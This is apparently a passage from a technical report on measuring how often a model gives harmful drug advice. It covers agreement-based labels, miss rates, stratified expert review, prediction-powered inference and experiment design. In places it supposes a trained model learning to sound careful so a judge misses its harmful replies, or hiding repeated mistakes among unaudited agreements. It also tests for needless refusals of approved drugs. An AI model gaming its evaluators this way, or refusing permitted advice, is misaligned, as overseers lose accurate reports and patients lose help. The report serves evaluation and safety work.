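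Developers could test the combination by training four copies of one model. The first would learn only from checked yes/no questions about drugs, and the second from the same questions plus an agreement loss on patients' messages. The third would use the agreement loss alone, and the fourth would train like the second, but with wrong answers marked as correct. If the second copy gave no safer advice than the first, the agreement loss would have added nothing. If the fourth improved as much as the second, the benefit would have come from practice with the formats, not from the checked labels.

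## Testing carried labels on open-ended replies

Developers can check whether carried labels are reliable by asking experts to label some open-ended replies without seeing the carried labels, then comparing the two sets. They can learn a lot from a few hundred expert labels if harmful replies are common, but if harmful replies are rare, most of the work is finding enough of them to test the carried labels on.

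### Why misses need their own measurement

Suppose a model writes 10,000 replies to patients on warfarin, and 100 of them are harmful. A guarantee that at most 1% of the carried labels are wrong allows 100 mistakes, so a program that labelled every reply safe would meet the guarantee while missing all 100 harmful replies.

Let π be the share of replies that are harmful, m the miss rate (the share of harmful replies labelled safe) and f the share of harmless replies labelled harmful. Then:

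Overall error = π·m + (1 − π)·f

The second term can't be negative, so the overall error limits the miss rate only through:

m ≤ overall error / π

With both at 1%, the limit is 100%. To guarantee a miss rate below 10% this way, developers would need an overall error below 0.1%, but the limit of e₁ + d was 19% in the earlier example.

Developers cannot calculate the miss rate from the agreement rate either. Suppose the two formats agree on 8,600 of the 10,000 replies, or 86%, and developers treat all of those as safe. The miss rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 100 harmful replies are among the 1,400 disagreements, to 100%, if they are all among the agreements.

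Medical testing has the same problem. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discourages using overall agreement on its own. In one of its examples, a test is right for 212 of 220 people, or 96%, but misses 7 of the 51 who have the condition. With so few cases, the detection rate of 86.3% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 74.3% to 93.2%.

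False alarms also need to be measured separately. When harm is rare, most flags can be wrong, as with the earlier matcher that was right 95% of the time. A test set in which half the examples are harmful doesn't show this, so *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that flags harmful text, reports the share of flags that are correct at assumed harm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

Average accuracy can rise even when a classifier catches fewer harmful cases at a low false-alarm rate. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), letting classifiers reason before answering improved their overall accuracy. But with false alarms limited to 1%, one safety classifier caught 13.8% of harmful cases with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

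### How many replies experts need to read

Suppose experts identify n harmful replies and the carried labels catch all of them. If the true miss rate were m, the chance of seeing no misses would be (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n

If there are no misses among 300 harmful replies, the upper limit on the miss rate is therefore about 1%. The limit rises to about 1.6% with one miss and about 2.6% with three.

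If 1% of replies are harmful, a pharmacist would need to read about 30,000 random replies to find 300 harmful ones. At two minutes each, that would take about 1,000 hours.

A team could accept a less precise answer. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested programs that search records of AI test runs for flaws in the tests. They calculated that 100 confirmed flaws would let them estimate a detection rate of 85% to within about 8.5 percentage points either way. They had trouble finding that many, even though they deliberately read a larger share of the records their programs flagged than of the rest. They estimated one program's detection rate at 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%.

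Reading more of the suspicious cases is a form of stratified sampling, in which developers divide the replies into groups and sample each group at its own rate. Each reply then gets a weight equal to the size of its group divided by the number of replies read from it. Suppose a drug lookup flags 5,000 of 100,000 replies, and pharmacists read 500 from each group:

| Group | Replies | Read | Harmful replies found | Weight | Estimated harmful replies |
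|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 95,000 | 500 | 1 | 190 | 190 |

The weighted estimate is 990 harmful replies, or about 1%. Without weights, the sample would suggest 8.1%.

Suppose the carried labels were "safe" for 20 of the 80 flagged harmful replies and for the one unflagged harmful reply. The estimated miss rate is then (200 + 190) / 990, or 39%. If the pharmacists had not drawn that unflagged reply, the estimate would have been 25%. One harmful reply in 500 is also compatible with about 900 in the whole unflagged group, which would raise the miss rate to about 65%. Stratified sampling finds harmful replies with less reviewing, but the unflagged group still needs a large sample.

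Developers should not form the groups by agreement alone, because shared errors would then fall in the group that experts read least. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found the same danger in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, which compared ways to allocate a fixed number of human labels. Sampling some groups more heavily sometimes helped, but it increased the error when human judgements varied widely among replies with confident automatic scores. They recommend grouping replies by score and sampling each group in proportion to its size. That is sensible for estimating an average, but they studied preferences and whether sources supported an answer, not rare harms. To estimate a miss rate, developers will usually also need to oversample the suspicious group.

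### Correcting many cheap labels with a few expert ones

To estimate how often a model gives harmful advice, developers can combine carried labels on many replies with expert labels on a few. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses the expert labels to measure how far the cheap ones are off on average, then subtracts that error:

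Estimated harm rate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) − (1/n) Σ [ f(xᵢ) − yᵢ ]

The first sum covers N replies that have only carried labels, where f is 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe". The second covers n replies that also have an expert label, y. The 95% interval is approximately:

Estimate ± 1.96 · √( Var(f − y)/n + Var(f)/N )

Suppose carried labels mark 0.6% of 100,000 replies as harmful. Pharmacists read another 1,000 replies chosen at random and find ten harmful ones. The carried labels caught five of the ten, missed five and raised one false alarm, so they understated the harm rate in this sample by 0.4 percentage points. Adding that to 0.6% gives a corrected estimate of 1.0%, with an interval of about 0.5% to 1.5%. The expert labels alone would give the same estimate with a wider interval, about 0.4% to 1.6%. Using the carried labels narrows the interval about as much as adding 640 expert labels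 would.

If the carried labels had marked everything safe, the formula would have returned the experts' own estimate. Bad labels make the method less useful but don't bias its estimate. So when the two formats disagree and a reply has no carried label, developers can give it any fixed value, such as 0.1.

The guarantee holds only if the expert-labelled replies are a random sample of the same kind of messages, or if developers adjust for the difference. As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, the carried labels must also come from a system that did not learn from the data used for the estimate, so developers can't use the pharmacists' 1,000 replies both to tune the matching rule and to make the correction. The method corrects an average, so it doesn't show which of the 100,000 labels are wrong.

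Carried labels may be accurate for ibuprofen and inaccurate for naproxen. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) handles this by correcting the estimate for each group separately and weighting the results by group size. A multiplier, λ, sets how much each group's estimate relies on the carried labels, from 0, which ignores them, to near 1, which uses them almost fully.

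Methods more complex than grouping may not help much. After Liu and colleagues had sorted replies into ten groups by score, the best fixed correction reduced the average squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main tests. Some procedures used early labels to decide where to collect the rest, but their "95%" intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Groups and a weighted average of expert labels are a good starting point for a team new to these methods.

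### When the experts are wrong

Even a small rate of expert error can badly distort a measurement of rare harm. Suppose pharmacists recognise all 100 harmful replies among 10,000 but also mark 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. They then label 199 replies as harmful, of which 99 are harmless. Measured against the pharmacists' labels, perfect carried labels would seem to miss almost half of the harmful replies.

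Errors of this size are realistic. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automatic evaluator with human labels on whether attacks had made models misbehave. The two disagreed on 84 responses. Reviewers labelled these again without seeing either verdict, and changed the human label on 18.

The reviewers rechecked only the responses on which the evaluator and the first human label disagreed, so mistakes common to both remained. The FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution and advises against using it to estimate accuracy, because two tests that agree "may both be wrong". It says researchers must also check at least some of the agreements against a trusted standard.

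For drug advice, a second pharmacist should read every reply that the first one marks as harmful, along with a random sample of those marked safe. Neither pharmacist should see the carried label. In Mohl and colleagues' final test, the human graders could see the programs' verdicts, which may have biased their grades towards agreement. Mohl and colleagues also warn that the graders may have missed some flaws. Of these checks, only the second reading of replies marked safe can find such misses.

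### Sending disagreements to people

A labelling method can abstain by giving no label and passing the reply to a person. It makes sense to abstain when the formats disagree. In the example with 10,000 replies, pharmacists would receive the 1,400 on which the formats disagreed.

Shared errors are in the other 8,600, so pharmacists also need to read a random sample of those. If they read 300 and find no harm, the harm rate among agreements is probably below 1%. But 1% of 8,600 is 86 replies, so most of the 100 harmful replies could still have passed. Finding no harm in 3,000 agreeing pairs, collected over a longer period, would lower the limit to 0.1%, or about nine replies per batch.

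Abstentions also have to appear in the results. Suppose a method catches 60 of 100 harmful replies, labels 10 safe and abstains on 30. Its miss rate is 14% if developers leave out the abstentions, 10% if a pharmacist catches all 30, and 40% if nobody reads them. The FDA similarly suggests that researchers with unclear test results report accuracy twice, counting the unclear results once as positive and once as negative.

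Training for agreement can make abstention less useful. If disagreements fall from 14% to 4%, pharmacists receive 400 replies instead of 1,400. That saves time if the model has corrected its free text. But if it has learned to repeat its yes/no mistakes, the harmful replies now count as agreements, which pharmacists mostly don't read. Developers therefore need a new audit of agreements after each round of training. Canavan and colleagues warn that where nobody can check the answers, a method's failure may stay hidden until it causes serious harm.

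### Tests for the trained model

Developers who train a model on carried labels also need to test the result. The experiments in earlier sections suggest six tests.

| Test | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and wrong hints | Some patients say a doctor approved ibuprofen; others say they have always taken it | The model ignores both |
| Moved hints | Put the same sentence at the start, middle and end of the message | The advice changes |
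| New formats and topics | Hold back some drugs and some kinds of message from training | Only familiar cases improve |
| Same scorer | The same pharmacists judge the answers in both formats | The gap between formats disappears |
| Control without the constraint | Train a copy on the same messages without requiring agreement | The copy improves as much |
| Safety evaluation after training | Repeat the tests for harmful requests, flattery and needless refusals | Any of them gets worse |

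If the gap disappears in the fourth test, it came from scoring. Results also depend on how a program reads the replies. Gupta and colleagues found that, on up to a fifth of prompts, the answer implied by a model's first token differed from the answer it went on to write. Gringras found that replacing a model judge with a keyword search for refusals would have changed four of five exploratory findings and reversed some of them.

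Developers should test the version they plan to release. After Gupta and colleagues briefly gave their trained models ordinary instruction training, the models followed hints more often again. The original model also followed hints more often after the same training, which suggests that much of the increase was a general effect of the extra training. Africa and Mani recommend attacking the model again after consistency training, especially if its size has changed.

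### An experiment on the whole chain

The previous section proposed comparing four copies of a model. A full test of whether agreement carries safety from checked questions to free text requires three more arms, one of which is the original model.

| Arm | Training on yes/no questions about drugs | Training on patients' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None |
| Checked only | Correct answers | None |
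| Full chain | Correct answers | Agreement constraint |
| Self-training | Correct answers | The model's own replies, whether or not they agree |
| Agreement only | None | Agreement constraint |
| Wrong key | Wrong answers marked as correct | Agreement constraint |
| Expert labels | Correct answers | A few hundred replies approved by pharmacists |

The full-chain and self-training arms should use the same messages and the same number of training steps, so that they differ only in the constraint. The last arm tests whether paying pharmacists to label free text directly would have worked better.

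The main measure is the share of new replies that two pharmacists judge to contain harmful advice or leave out an essential warning, without knowing which arm each reply came from. If harm fell from 1% to 0.5%, the team would need about 4,700 replies per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A set of difficult messages is more practical. If the original model gives harmful advice on 20% of them, about 900 replies per arm are enough to detect a fall to 15%. If each pharmacist spends two minutes on every reply, judging all seven arms takes 420 hours in total.

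The team should choose the difficult messages by their content, because if it chose messages the original model had already failed on, some new replies would be better by chance in every arm. Half the messages should involve drugs that were not in training. The team would need a separate random sample to measure how often the model harms ordinary patients. Each arm also needs several training runs, because Africa and Mani's results varied widely between runs, and that variation will widen the margins of error.

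A model judge could replace some of the pharmacists' work, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than measuring one, because a correction that suits one model's replies may not suit another's. Suppose 20% of replies are harmful in both the checked-only and full-chain arms. If the judge misses 10% of the harmful replies in the first arm and 40% in the second, where the model has learned to sound careful, it will report rates of 18% and 12%. The team would see a six-point improvement even though the true rates are equal. It therefore needs expert labels from every arm. It also should not count the judge's labels as expert ones when it plans the sample, because that makes a study look more sensitive than it is (*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026).

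The team should also record three secondary measures:

- how often the two formats agree, and how many agreeing pairs are harmful
- how often the model rejects ibuprofen for patients whose doctors have approved it
- how the model performs on general safety and knowledge tests

Before training, the team should write down what result would count against the method. Gupta and colleagues did this, and only 14 of their 27 scored predictions held. A small study can miss a real difference, so failing to find one does not show that two set-ups perform equally well. Gringras set a margin in advance and treated two set-ups as equivalent only if the difference was reliably within two points. For the drug experiment, the team could decide that an improvement of less than five points on the difficult messages would not justify the method.

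The clearest result against carrying labels would be a large rise in agreement without safer advice. For example, agreement might rise from 86% to 95% in the full-chain arm while harmful replies stayed at 15% both there and in the self-training arm. With 900 replies in each arm, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 3.3 points either way, which would rule out a five-point benefit from the constraint. A result in favor of carrying labels would require the full chain to beat both the self-training arm and the wrong-key arm. If advice improved only for familiar drugs, the method might still be useful, but developers would need checked questions about every drug they wanted to cover.
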